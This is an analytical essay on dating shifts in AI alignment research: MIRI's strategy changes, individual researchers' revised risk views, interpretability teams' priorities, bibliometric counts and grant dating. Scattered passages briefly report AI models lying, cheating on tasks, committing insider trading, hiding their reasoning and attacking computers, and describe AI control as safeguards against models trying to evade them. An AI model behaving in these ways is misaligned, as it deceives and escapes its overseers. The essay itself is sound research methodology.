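Belief and money were both involved from the start in MIRI's main project of 2017 to 2020, a search for foundations that did not rely on gradient descent. In *MIRI 2017 fundraiser and strategy update*, MIRI said that it had wanted since 2015 to run several research programmes once it could support a larger team, and that it was now going ahead after its view of the strategic landscape had changed.

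By November 2018 MIRI's leadership was enthusiastic. Nate Soares wrote in MIRI's *2018 Update* that "none of us expect this research to die soon", and that some staff hoped it would eventually provide a way to approach the whole list of basic alignment problems. He also argued that MIRI was an unusually good place for such work and would remain so for a good number of years. The same post reported "significant financial success" and invited software engineers to apply, so Soares had reasons to sound confident other than his own beliefs about the research.

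In December 2019, while raising money from donors, MIRI reported "steady progress" but disappointment with the concrete results. On 21 December 2020, Soares announced that its 2017 project had largely failed. The change therefore happened within about a year, and GPT-3 came out in the middle of that period. Many of MIRI's researchers had spent the pandemic living and working in small groups in the countryside, starting in March 2020. MIRI credited this arrangement with faster feedback and more changes of direction, the biggest of which was abandoning the 2017 project. That puts the decision between March and December 2020, a period that still includes GPT-3's release.

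Soares blamed the slow pace and did not mention GPT-3. He wasn't sure whether the fault lay in MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory.

If the readers code the December 2019 statement as favourable because of "steady progress", the loss of faith could have followed GPT-3. If they code it as mixed because of the disappointment, confidence began to fall between November 2018 and December 2019, before GPT-3 existed. "Mixed" seems the better code, since a group asking for donations has little reason to volunteer disappointment.

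In *MIRI 2020 updates and strategy*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, MIRI called its funding situation good, although it had listed about $6.4 million in support for 2020 against slightly more than $7.4 million in spending. MIRI also had not given up on agent foundations, which had continued alongside the 2017 project and produced the public results it found most interesting that year. A codebook without a separate entry for the 2017 project would wrongly record a change of mind about agent foundations.

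For some research areas, MIRI predicted how much progress it would make and later scored the predictions, which gives a better record of its beliefs about tractability than any strategy post. But *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) grouped the areas differently. For 2016, MIRI had expected little progress on Vingean reflection, which concerns how an agent can reason about agents smarter than itself, and significant progress on value learning and error tolerance, but the opposite happened. The new grouping put most of this work into one category, where the errors cancelled out. MIRI pointed this out itself, and anyone coding its forecasts should keep the original categories.

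MIRI's next change is harder to date. In January 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced in *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Hope of anyone finding a technical solution in time had declined, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some staff more than they expected. Meanwhile, the public and policymakers had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had predicted.

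In December 2020 MIRI was still looking for research plans that might work, so the interval in which it changed its mind starts there. Bourgon dated the change of strategy to 2023, but Eliezer Yudkowsky had written in late 2021 that he saw no way out "through hard work alone". If he was speaking for MIRI, the interval could end two years earlier. Bourgon had become chief executive only the autumn before he wrote, and one colleague added a dissent arguing that research was still MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term. An organisation's published view can change because a different person is writing it, so analysts should code the views of named individuals where they can.

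The same announcement shows why tractability and overall risk need separate fields. MIRI had become less hopeful about technical research, but its leaders thought the overall situation looked a little less bleak than a year before, because governments might act. Those two changes would partly cancel out on a single scale of optimism.

### Two researchers around the start of 2026

David Dalrymple is a programme director at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder. Transformer reported that in January 2026 he cut his estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. He found current models more aligned than he had expected, and he was optimistic about using trusted AI systems to monitor stronger ones.

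The estimate assumes no further progress, so it can't have fallen because he expected future research to succeed. On his earlier figures, solving alignment completely could have reduced extinction risk by at most 40 to 50 percentage points, and on his later figures by at most 5 to 8. Someone could accept those numbers and still think any particular agenda is just as tractable as before.

Transformer gives no date for the higher estimate, so the interval has only an end date. It also mentions no change of job. Dalrymple's case is still relevant to whether beliefs or funding changed first, because he helps decide what a public agency funds.

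In late November 2025, shortly before leaving his job for another, Adrià Garriga-Alonso argued in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* that existing tools would probably be enough to make AI systems follow their developers' intentions. He said he was fairly convinced, "more and more so over time". He wrote that models were hard to make dishonest by prompting alone and that they cheated on tasks less than he would have expected from their training. He also cited an experiment by Cundy and Gleave in which training against a lie detector cut a model's rate of lying from 25% to 5%. He defended the same position that month in a recorded debate, *Will we get alignment by default?*, so there are two consecutive statements of the new view.

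The start of the interval is again missing. Garriga-Alonso's posts on interpretability, which run to May 2025, show only what he was working on. In his interview with McLean, he said he saw no reason to expect anything other than deep learning to deliver the breakthroughs before human-level AI. That statement is about *p*, his credence about methods, not *t*, his belief about tractability.

He may have formed the belief before he saw some of the evidence he cites. He says one result, about how strongly a model's instructions determine whether it commits insider trading, confirmed his hypothesis more neatly than he expected. He must already have had the hypothesis when he read about the result.

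Garriga-Alonso's public statement came before his resignation and went against his interest in keeping an alignment job. He also made the related point that people working on a problem have an incentive to make it seem bigger. But he could have decided to leave before he wrote the post. FAR.AI's staff profile, *Adrià Garriga-Alonso*, describes his work at the research group in the past tense but gives no leaving date, so the December date rests on Transformer's report.

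In a note he later added to the LessWrong version of *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, Garriga-Alonso called his footnote on insider trading naive, "perhaps like the rest of the post". The note is undated, and the copy on his own site doesn't include it. Two coders who found different copies could disagree about whether he still stood by his argument. Analysts should save each version with the date they retrieved it.

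### Interpretability in 2025 and 2026

The interpretability team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, long aimed mainly to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team had moved substantially towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. By the team's account, then, the change happened between about December 2025 and December 2026, while its employer stayed the same.

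Most of the stated reasons concern the need for the work. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only their outputs may miss problems. AI systems had also attacked real people's computers, and investigators wanted to know why. Lindsey also cites tractability, saying that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is going better. A codebook should record need and tractability separately, because greater need could have changed the team's priorities even if nobody had become more pessimistic about full explanation.

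Some of this evidence is too recent to have started the shift. One of Lindsey's examples of unwritten reasoning comes from Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic introduced in November 2026, near the end of the year in question. That example may explain why the team is continuing in this direction.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar move earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that over the past year they had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly and measuring progress by experiment. Since two rival companies moved the same way, one company's budget is unlikely to explain both shifts. But the companies could have had the same commercial reason to shift, since both build and sell models and could use monitoring tools soon. Anthropic's researchers could also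 have read DeepMind's announcement, so the two shifts may not be independent.

Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire changed his mind in the opposite direction. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he wrote that the outlook for understanding networks in detail might be far better than he had feared. Much of the field, including him, had believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. After many months of studying neurons, he decided that researchers had misread the evidence. In an early image model, almost no neurons in the last layer were interpretable. With ordinary improvements in design, and no change in size or training data, 99–100% of them were easy to interpret. Cammarata is a very clear example of someone citing a new result as the reason for a new view of tractability, though the new view also suits his employer.

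| Who | What changed | Interval | Job or money nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, on its 2017 project | Tractability, down | December 2019 to December 2020 | Funding good; some staff leaving after the decision |
| MIRI, on technical alignment | Tractability, down; overall outlook, slightly up | December 2020 to late 2021 or 2023 | New chief executive in autumn 2023 |
| Dalrymple | Overall risk, down | Unknown to January 2026 | None reported |
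| Garriga-Alonso | Tractability of existing methods, up; risk, down | Unknown to November 2025 | Quit in December 2025 |
| Anthropic's interpretability team | Priorities; tractability of full explanation, down | About December 2025 to December 2026 | Same employer |

### Silence, employers and afterthoughts

These people and teams are known to have changed their minds only because they announced it, and others keep quiet. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* describes a researcher who was fairly sure that alignment would be solved by default. When he told people, they asked whether he was really more than 99% sure and whether he shouldn't keep working for the sake of the remaining 1%. A few such conversations could easily persuade someone not to write a post. From 2018, MIRI's policy was to keep most new research private by default, so for two years outsiders could read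 its optimism but not the technical work behind it.

Employers can also make it easier to stay silent or agree. *What just happened?* argues that alignment researchers are often less open to alternatives because they want to remain part of networks of money and power. If so, some would state a new view only after leaving. An analyst who saw the new job and then the new opinion would wrongly conclude that the job had changed the person's mind. Comparing what people write in the months before and after a departure would show how common this is, but people also leave for other reasons. Geoffrey Irving wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, for family reasons, that his reasons for joining still held, and that he planned to start an alignment nonprofit.

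People who have made a decision tend to collect arguments for it, so the best check is whether they gave the same reason in writing before deciding. MIRI does fairly well on this test, because it recorded its disappointment with the 2017 project a year before dropping it. For Anthropic's team, the equivalent evidence would be planning documents from late 2025, before most of the incidents Lindsey cites.

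Analysts can date a change of mind to a narrow interval if the person posts every month, but only to a wide one, or not at all, if the person publishes a paper every two years. The precisely dated changes therefore belong mostly to people who post often. Counting each person once, however much they wrote, stops a few prolific writers from dominating the averages, but it doesn't correct for the absence of people who wrote nothing.

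Missing statements can affect the estimate more than any coding error. Suppose a list has 100 names, and only 40 of those people left enough statements to show whether they changed their minds. If 24 of the 40 did, the obvious estimate is 60%. But the true figure for the whole list could be anywhere from 24%, if none of the other 60 changed their minds, to 84%, if they all did. Old grant applications from the 60 could narrow that range, although applicants wrote them to please a funder.

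## Tracking research topics on arXiv, the Alignment Forum and at conferences

Many researchers who never announce a change of mind still leave a record of their research topics in what they publish. For alignment, most of that record is in three places: arXiv, where researchers post papers, usually before peer review; the Alignment Forum, a curated site opened in 2018 for shorter and less finished work; and the large machine-learning conferences, which publish peer-reviewed papers. Tracking each agenda over time requires assigning every paper to an agenda, and those assignments can move the apparent date of a change by years.

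### Keywords, clusters and rubrics

The easiest method is a keyword query. The analyst lists phrases that mark a topic, searches titles and abstracts for them, and counts the matches in each year. Juric, Sandic and Brcic made an early count of this kind in *AI safety* (2020). They wrote 13 queries and adjusted them in Scopus, a database of academic publications, until about 90% of a sample of the results was relevant. Then they ran the queries in two other databases. They found that research had grown strongly since 2015, and that interpretability had contributed most to the growth.

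They checked the results their queries returned but not the papers the queries missed. Their query for value alignment, the problem of giving AI systems human values, also required the words "artificial" and "ethics", so it would have missed a technical paper whose database entry never mentioned ethics. They had no query for agent foundations. They left out verifiability and some other areas because no query for them gave clean, relevant results, so a topic can be missing from a keyword history only because it is hard to search for.

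Clustering finds topics without a list drawn up in advance. A model converts each title and abstract into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts on similar subjects. An algorithm groups texts with similar embeddings, and a person reads the groups and names them. In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) did this with 707 arXiv papers and 2,138 Alignment Forum posts. They had to choose the number of groups beforehand and picked five, which they named agent alignment (mostly reinforcement learning, or training by reward), alignment foundations, tool alignment (systems such as language models that turn an input into an output), AI governance and value alignment.

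These clusters are not the same as agendas. Kirchner and colleagues note that the number of clusters is partly subjective and that articles with similar wording can belong to different agendas. Christiano, for instance, has 29 articles in their value alignment cluster and 13 in tool alignment. No cluster corresponds to prosaic alignment, so some of the turn could have happened within clusters without changing their sizes.

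Others have found clustering too crude for this sort of question. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used it for a first look at 3,550 papers on AI safety and AI ethics, then switched to coding by hand because the clusters could not separate individual risks. Arb Research tried automated clustering for the 2025 edition of its annual *Shallow Review* of technical AI safety and judged the results poor.

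The third method is a classifier, which decides whether each paper belongs to a category that a person has already defined. It can be a statistical model trained on labelled examples or a language model that follows a written rubric. A 2026 conference tracker used a language model with a written rubric to classify all 55,794 papers that three leading conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) had accepted since 2019, based on their titles and abstracts. The model first chose between broad classes, such as safety, fairness and general capabilities. It then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 topics and scored how central safety was to the paper. The model classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as safety research.

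A rubric can catch a paper that avoids the usual vocabulary, but forcing each paper into one topic creates other errors. The tracker has 34 papers on scheming and deception and only five on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it. A paper about training a deceptive model fits both topics but is counted under only one. This subject also needs two labels, one for whether the authors ran experiments on existing models and one for what they assume about future AI. Abstracts usually make the first clear but seldom state the assumption, which is what made work prosaic in Christiano's original sense.

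### Estimating precision and recall

Precision is the share of the papers a method selects that really belong to the topic. Recall is the share of the papers on the topic that the method selects. If both are known, the analyst can correct the count:

true number ≈ number selected × precision / recall

Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham (2023), in *Identifying AI Research*, measured the precision and recall of methods for finding AI research in general, treating the subject labels that authors and editors give papers on arXiv as correct. A search with a long list of keywords had 79% precision and 62% recall. A classifier trained on the labels had 89% precision and 87% recall. They also tested the methods on papers from top AI conferences, nearly all of which should count as AI research. The keyword search found 50% of them and the classifier found 81%, although the classifier had seen many of those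 papers in training. In a much larger collection, their four methods together selected five million papers, but all four agreed on only about 595,000.

Alignment has no such answer key, so an analyst has to make one by reading a sample of the papers the method selected and a sample of those it rejected. Suppose a method selects 1,000 papers out of 50,000. The analyst reads 200 of the 1,000 and finds that 160 belong, so precision is 80% and about 800 of the selected papers belong. The analyst then reads 1,000 of the 49,000 rejected papers and finds four that belong, which implies 196 missed papers and a recall of 800/996, or 80%. Because that estimate rests on only four papers, the 95% interval runs from about 50 missed papers to about 500, so recall could be anywhere from 61% to 94%. Reading more of the papers that the method came close to selecting, and weighting them to correct for the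 oversampling, would narrow the range faster than reading more at random.

The analyst has to measure a query's recall, the share of relevant papers it finds, separately for every year, because recall can change even when the number of papers doesn't. If researchers write 400 papers a year on a topic, and the query finds 40% of them in 2018 and 80% in 2024, the count doubles from 160 to 320.

False positives matter most when a topic is rare. The tracker counted nine safety papers among the 2,701 that the conferences accepted in 2019. If the model had wrongly selected just 0.3% of the other papers, those errors would account for eight of the nine. But it can't have wrongly selected more than nine papers, or 0.33% of that year's total. At that rate, about 40 of the 999 safety papers it counted in 2026 would be errors. Most of the growth is therefore real, unless the model makes many more mistakes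 on recent papers. It might, since far more papers now concern language models and are close to the boundary of what counts as safety research. The tracker's makers published the model's reasoning for each safety paper, so anyone could check a sample from each year.

### The main maps

Two other maps of the field also use language models, but only after a keyword search. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one of 216 handwritten keywords, then had a language model remove the irrelevant ones, which left 6,442. They wanted to measure how separately safety and ethics researchers work, and found that 83% of collaborations were within one of the two groups. They left out arXiv partly because it has no peer review and partly because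 the same paper often appears both there and at a conference.

For its 2025 review, Arb Research collected every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, all papers by about 120 researchers, and posts from the Alignment Forum and the related forum LessWrong. A language model discarded the least relevant items, along with some good ones, and people then reviewed the rest by hand. They sorted about 800 links into roughly 70 agendas, and an item could appear under more than one. This is probably the best available picture of a single year's research, but also the hardest to extend to other years.

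A 2026 dataset on the history of AI safety has yearly arXiv keyword counts for 23 research directions, starting in 2015. Each query joins several synonyms and searches only certain arXiv subject sections. The directions overlap, so adding up their counts includes many papers twice. The dataset's compiler also ran a combined query that counts each paper once, and found 351 safety papers in 2021 and 3,813 in 2025.

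The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) produced the broadest map by training a classifier to apply a definition that its partners at Georgetown University had tested on sample papers. The definition covers robustness, explainability and bias as well as alignment. It excludes research agendas, and papers are less likely to count if their main contribution is abstract, such as reframing a problem. Much of agent foundations, including MIRI's 2014 agenda, is work of this kind, so ETO's total would hardly have changed even if the field had abandoned agent foundations completely.

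| Map | Where it looks | How it sorts | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juric and colleagues | Three academic databases, 1985–2019 | 13 keyword queries | Separate counts for each topic |
| Kirchner and colleagues | arXiv and the Alignment Forum, to March 2022 | Clustering | 707 papers and 2,138 posts |
| Conference tracker | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Language model with a rubric | 2,328 of 55,794 papers |
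| arXiv keyword counts | arXiv, 2015–2026 | Keyword queries for 23 directions | 3,813 papers in 2025 |
| Arb Research | arXiv, forums and other sites, December 2024 to November 2025 | Search, language model, then by hand | About 800 links |
| Roytburg and Miller | 12 conferences, 2020–2025 | 216 keywords, then a language model | 6,442 of 102,329 papers |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | Two ethics conferences; safety papers from earlier reviews, organisations and individuals | Clustering, then by hand | 3,550 papers |
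| ETO | English-language research of all kinds | Trained classifier | About 45,000 papers, 2018–2023 |

The maps show different growth rates for the field, mostly because their definitions of the field differ. Between 2020 and 2024, the tracker's count of safety papers rose 14-fold, from 26 to 370. Over the same years, Roytburg and Miller's count of safety and ethics papers rose less than fourfold, from 510 to 1,871. Ethics papers were already common in 2020, so including them makes the growth look slower.

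Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's map would bias a study of whether research follows money. They gathered most of their safety papers from a list of organisations and from researchers named in earlier surveys, and they left out blog posts because these usually lack usable publication data. The map would therefore largely miss people who lost their funding and carried on alone, writing mainly on forums, and such a study needs to include them.

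### How collecting papers creates trends

Kirchner and colleagues initially found a false decline in alignment research on arXiv. Their count of papers dropped sharply after 2019, while Alignment Forum posts kept rising. Taken at face value, this would have meant that researchers stopped writing alignment papers just before GPT-3. They suspected their data because they had started from a bibliography compiled in 2020 and added later papers by hand. They trained a classifier to distinguish the alignment papers they had from other papers that those papers cited, ran it on arXiv's main AI section, and added everything that scored above 75%. With these additions, the number of arXiv papers rose about as fast as the number of forum posts.

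That is good evidence against the decline, but weaker evidence for the growth that replaced it. The classifier added 4,621 papers to the original 707, so it chose most of the papers behind the new trend. In testing, it ranked a random alignment paper above a random other paper only about three times in four. The test was hard because the other papers were ones that alignment researchers cite, which resemble their own, so the classifier should do better on AI papers in general. But nobody has reported what share of the added papers are about alignment.

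A single search term can badly distort a count. The compiler of the arXiv keyword counts first searched for interpretability papers with a query that included the bare word "interpretability". This brought in many ordinary machine learning papers, such as work explaining the output of medical or financial models. Removing that word cut the count severalfold. The narrower query finds 34 papers in 2020, 69 in 2021, 125 in 2023 and 657 in 2025. An analyst who used the wider query would see a large, well-established field in 2020 and might conclude that interpretability was popular long before alignment funders took an interest in it.

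Names also come into use late. On arXiv, the phrase "agent foundations" barely appears before 2024, although MIRI adopted the name in 2016. Searching for the phrase would therefore put the agenda's rise in 2024, the year MIRI announced that research was no longer its priority. It would help to search for older terms, such as "logical uncertainty", and to look for papers that cite the agenda's early publications, since citations don't depend on what anyone later called the work.

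Adding synonyms to a query fixes some of this, but if the synonyms are recent terms, most of the papers they add will be recent too. The compiler of the keyword counts warns that much of the apparent jump in individual topics came from widening the queries. The query for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs, finds 25 papers in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. But it also searches for direct preference optimisation, an alternative introduced only in 2023. And by 2025, companies routinely used both techniques to make commercial products more helpful, so many of the 1,777 papers probably have little to do with alignment as a research field.

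The number of links in a research review can rise because the reviewers searched harder, even if the field didn't grow. Arb Research's review had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, and Arb gave both reasons for the increase: "We looked harder and the field has grown." Nobody can say how much each contributed. Arb also changes the review's categories every year, so the share of links in a category can't be compared between editions.

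The 2026 history dataset has the same problem. Alongside its paper counts, it lists events such as new organisations and important publications. Foundations and strategy make up 67% of the events from 2005 to 2013 and 6% of those from 2024 to 2026. This drop is weaker evidence of the turn than it appears, because the first period has only nine events and the compiler searched recent years in much more detail.

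Two further artefacts come from the databases. Roytburg and Miller's total falls by about a third in 2025, from 1,871 to 1,275, because the proceedings of two of the largest conferences were not yet available. The other appears when two ETO reports are compared. In *The state of global AI safety research*, 40% of about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022 had American authors. In *Still a drop in the bucket*, the figure is 30% of about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023. Those percentages imply about 12,000 American articles in the first period and 13,500 in the second. Both could be right only if American researchers wrote very little of 2023's large output. A change in the underlying data is much more likely. Anyone building a series from a database like this should download all the years again at each update instead of adding the newest year to an old file.

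ETO's classifier may also have a built-in trend. Its developers trained it on labels from a set of rules, and they mention publication year as something a rule could use. If a rule treats recent papers as more likely to be about safety, some of the growth in the results could come from that rule.

Researchers can also respond to incentives by changing how they describe their work without changing the work itself. Someone who has studied robustness for ten years can add a sentence about AI safety to an abstract once the subject attracts grants and prestige. A keyword query would count the paper as new safety research, and a language model given only the abstract might well classify it the same way. An analyst could detect this by taking researchers who published before 2020 and comparing their methods sections from before and after they began to use the term.

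### What each outlet leaves out

The conference tracker lists few papers on some agendas. Over the eight years, it has 657 papers on interpretability, 457 on alignment training (which adjusts how models behave), 298 on adversarial robustness and 164 on scalable oversight. It has only 27 on agent foundations and nine on AI control, which designs safeguards that should work even if a model is trying to get around them.

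Much alignment work appears only on forums, as preprints or in workshops, so nine papers in eight years doesn't mean that few people believe in AI control. Kirchner and colleagues found a clear division between theoretical work, which tended to appear on the Alignment Forum, and applied work, which tended to appear on arXiv. An analyst who counts only conference papers would therefore conclude that the field had always been prosaic, while one who counts only forum posts would probably date the turn to experiments too late, because the researchers who made it first may have published elsewhere.

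Forum counts also depend heavily on a few people. Stuart Armstrong wrote or co-wrote 154 of the 988 articles in Kirchner and colleagues' alignment foundations cluster, almost one in six. If he had taken a year off, theoretical research would have appeared to decline. Counting active authors as well as articles would show that only one person had stopped writing.

### Counts and shares

A count can rise for an agenda that is losing ground. ETO found that safety research grew by 312% between 2018 and 2023 but remained about 2% of AI research, because the rest of AI grew too. The conference tracker gives a different result with its narrower definition:

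| Year | Papers on safety | All papers accepted | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Safety papers increased 111-fold between 2019 and 2026, while the conferences grew about 4.4-fold, so safety's share of papers rose about 25-fold. The largest proportional jump since 2020 came between 2023 and 2024, after most of the turn. Before that, the counts are too small to date most changes. For instance, chance could explain the rise from 31 papers in 2021 to 48 in 2022. Those 31 papers average fewer than two for each of the 17 topics, so the tracker can't show when any single agenda began growing quickly in those years. Adversarial robustness was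 the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability passed it in 2023.

The turn was a change within alignment, so each agenda's share of all alignment output is a better measure of it than safety's share of machine learning. But shares have to add up to 100%, so an agenda's share can fall just because others grew. Suppose theorists write 50 of the field's 100 papers in 2019 and 50 of its 500 papers in 2024. Their share has fallen from 50% to 10% even though none of them has left or changed their mind. An analyst needs both the count, which shows that the theorists carried on, and the share, which shows that newcomers didn't join them. Preferably, both would be reported separately for authors who were already publishing before 2020.

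### From choosing a project to publishing it

Even a perfect count of papers would date changes of belief too late. Suppose a researcher reads about GPT-3 in July 2020 and decides in August to work on language models. She finishes her old project in January 2021 and has results by September, when she posts the paper on arXiv and submits it to ICLR, which publishes it in the spring of 2022. She changed direction in 2020, but the change appears in 2021 on arXiv and in 2022 in the conference record. Open Philanthropy's awards for work on deep learning date from April 2022, so a yearly chart of conference papers would show research and funding changing in the same year, although she decided 20 months before the awards. If a reviewer had rejected the paper, the delay in publication could have made the research seem to come after the funding.

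Publication delays also make a sudden change look gradual. If every researcher switched topics on the same day, and their papers took between 6 and 24 months to appear, with every delay in that range equally likely, the new topic wouldn't appear for six months and would take 15 months to reach half its eventual level. The analyst can't correct for this by subtracting 15 months from every series, because the delay depends on the agenda and the outlet. A theorist can post an argument on the Alignment Forum within days, while a group that trains its own models may need a year. Comparing forum posts about one agenda with conference papers about another would make the first agenda look earlier even if both began together.

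Nobody seems to have measured these delays for alignment research, though it wouldn't be hard to do for a sample of papers. Authors could look up the date of their first project document, or analysts could use the first entry in the project's public code repository. Until someone does this, the safest choice is to treat the date of each paper's earliest public version as the latest date the work could have started.

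Research output is an imperfect proxy for belief in other ways too. A student may choose a topic because their supervisor works on it, and an employee may work on whatever the team needs. A paper showing that an interpretability method fails still counts as an interpretability paper. A rise in papers can therefore result from jobs and grants alone, or even from growing doubt.

People can also believe in work that never appears in public. ETO's *Documentation* warns that companies may not publish their research, or even write it up. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time staff work on what it calls iterative alignment, mostly in the teams that adjust companies' models after their main training. Papers cover only part of what those people do. MIRI, the extreme case, kept most of its new research private, so a count of papers would have missed both its enthusiasm for its main project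 in 2018 and its decision to drop it in 2020.

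## Dating grants, budgets and jobs

The dates attached to a single grant can be more than a year apart, and the date in the funder's database is often the wrong one for testing whether money changed a researcher's direction. Jobs are even harder to date, because companies publish little about whom they hire for alignment or what those employees cost.

### The dates of a grant

In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced $10 million for AI safety, mainly for testing models. The Forum gave out about $4 million in November 2024 and a little over $5 million in December 2025. The first awards came 13 months after the announcement, compared with about six months for Open Philanthropy's 2021 call.

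The beginning of a grant is even harder to date. According to Open Philanthropy (2017), OpenAI first asked it about money for safety research, and it responded by proposing a grant. Its staff then visited OpenAI's office and consulted other organisations and their own technical advisers. The award of $30 million in March 2017 came at the end of this process. Two of those advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were OpenAI researchers who shared a house with Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, so the earliest relevant conversations may have left no record.

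| Date | What it can show | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| First conversation | When one researcher could have begun adapting plans to suit the funder | Emails and draft applications, seldom public |
| Call for proposals | When researchers in general could have done so | Funders' websites and forums |
| Decision | The latest date by which the funder favoured the grant | Award date in a database |
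| Publication | When other researchers could see what had won | Database entries and archived copies of them |
| Start or first payment | When the money could pay for work | Grant agreements, a few databases |
| End | When someone might have to leave or change topic | The same |

If researchers followed money, the date of the call for proposals or of the first conversation with a funder matters more than the award date. If funders selected researchers, the grant's start and end dates matter most, because people can stay in the field while a grant pays them. To test whether GPT-3 persuaded both funders and researchers, an analyst needs to know when the funder made up its mind. The decision date gives only the latest time this could have happened.

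Publication adds another delay. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, the funder usually adds a grant to its database within a few months. It sometimes waits for the recipient to announce the grant or groups similar grants in one entry, and in rare cases it publishes nothing. Under the earlier process described in Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages*, staff also wrote a page about the grant, and a backlog could delay publication. The delay could also be very short. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) gives March 2017 as both the award and the publication date. Because of these delays, the last few months of any series from the database will look lower than they were.

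The Ford Foundation lists approval, start and end dates separately for its grants. Alignment funders could do the same at almost no cost.

### Spreading grants over the years they cover

Counting a whole grant on its award date shows when the funder committed the money. To find how much money was paying for research in a given year, an analyst has to spread each grant over its term:

amount in the year = *A* × *m* / *M*

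*A* is the grant's size, *M* is the number of months it covers, and *m* is the number of those months that fall in the year. The OpenAI grant was $10 million a year for three years. If the term began in March 2017, the grant contributed $8.3 million in 2017, $10 million in each of 2018 and 2019, and $1.7 million in 2020. But *OpenAI — General Support*, the record kept by Open Philanthropy's main funding partner, Good Ventures, lists all $30 million under March 2017.

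The OpenAI grant accounts for most of the biggest jump in Open Philanthropy's early giving. In the 2026 history dataset, the funder's technical-safety total rises more than sixfold, from $6.6 million in 2016 to $43.2 million in 2017. Spreading the grant over its term reduces the 2017 figure to $21.5 million, about three times the 2016 total. Excluding the grant reduces it to $13.2 million, twice the 2016 total.

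There are decent reasons to exclude Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI from alignment funding. Open Philanthropy expected the main benefit to come from a partnership in which Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, and most of OpenAI's work at the time was general AI research. But Karnofsky planned to encourage alignment work there. An analyst who includes the grant could easily conclude that alignment funding took off in 2017, three years before GPT-3.

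The OpenAI grant has much less effect on the long-run trend. *Open Philanthropy’s AI grants* fits a straight line to the funder's annual AI giving from 2015 to 2021 and finds growth of $9.3 million a year. The line explains only 42% of the variation, and with seven points the trend could be due to chance (*p* = 0.11). Removing the grant would raise the growth estimate by about $1 million a year, because the award came before the middle of the period.

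Spreading a multi-year grant over its term can also prevent a false decline in funding for agent foundations. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) records $3.75 million over three years. Counting by award date puts the full amount in 2017 and none in 2018, when the grant was still worth $1.25 million a year to MIRI.

Some database entries give the length of the grant. Open Philanthropy describes one grant to the University of Oxford as lasting two years, and an "exit grant" to the Center for AI Safety as covering about one year of operations. If an entry gives no length, the analyst can assume 12 months, then repeat the calculation with 24 to see whether the order of events changes.

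Awards and spending can differ widely in the same year. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites an estimate by the Centre for Effective Altruism that the whole field spent about $9 million in 2017, when Open Philanthropy alone awarded almost five times that. Both figures could be about right, because much of the award money was for later years and for work outside safety.

### Counting each dollar once

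The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, gets roughly 40% to 50% of its money from Open Philanthropy. Adding the two funders' totals would count some dollars twice, so *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* leaves Open Philanthropy's grants to LTFF out of its chart. LTFF has also received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose main donor is the investor Jaan Tallinn, and that money needs the same correction.

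Other overlaps are easy to miss. The US National Science Foundation's $20 million programme on safe AI includes $5 million from Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures also lists the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends, so merging their databases would count the grants of the field's largest funder twice.

Which duplicate record to delete depends on whose decision the analyst wants to date. When Open Philanthropy gave LTFF $3.1 million in 2023, it showed confidence in LTFF's managers, who then chose the topics. A series on the funding of one agenda should therefore include LTFF's grants and omit Open Philanthropy's gift, while a series on Open Philanthropy's commitment to the field should include the gift and omit the grants.

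### Four funders, then governments

| Funder | Period | Grants for AI safety | Median AI safety grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | From 2015 | About $336 million | $257,000 |
| SFF | From 2019 | About $53 million | $100,000 |
| LTFF | From 2017 | About $10 million | $25,000 |
| FTX Future Fund | February to August 2022 | $19 million to $32 million | Not given |

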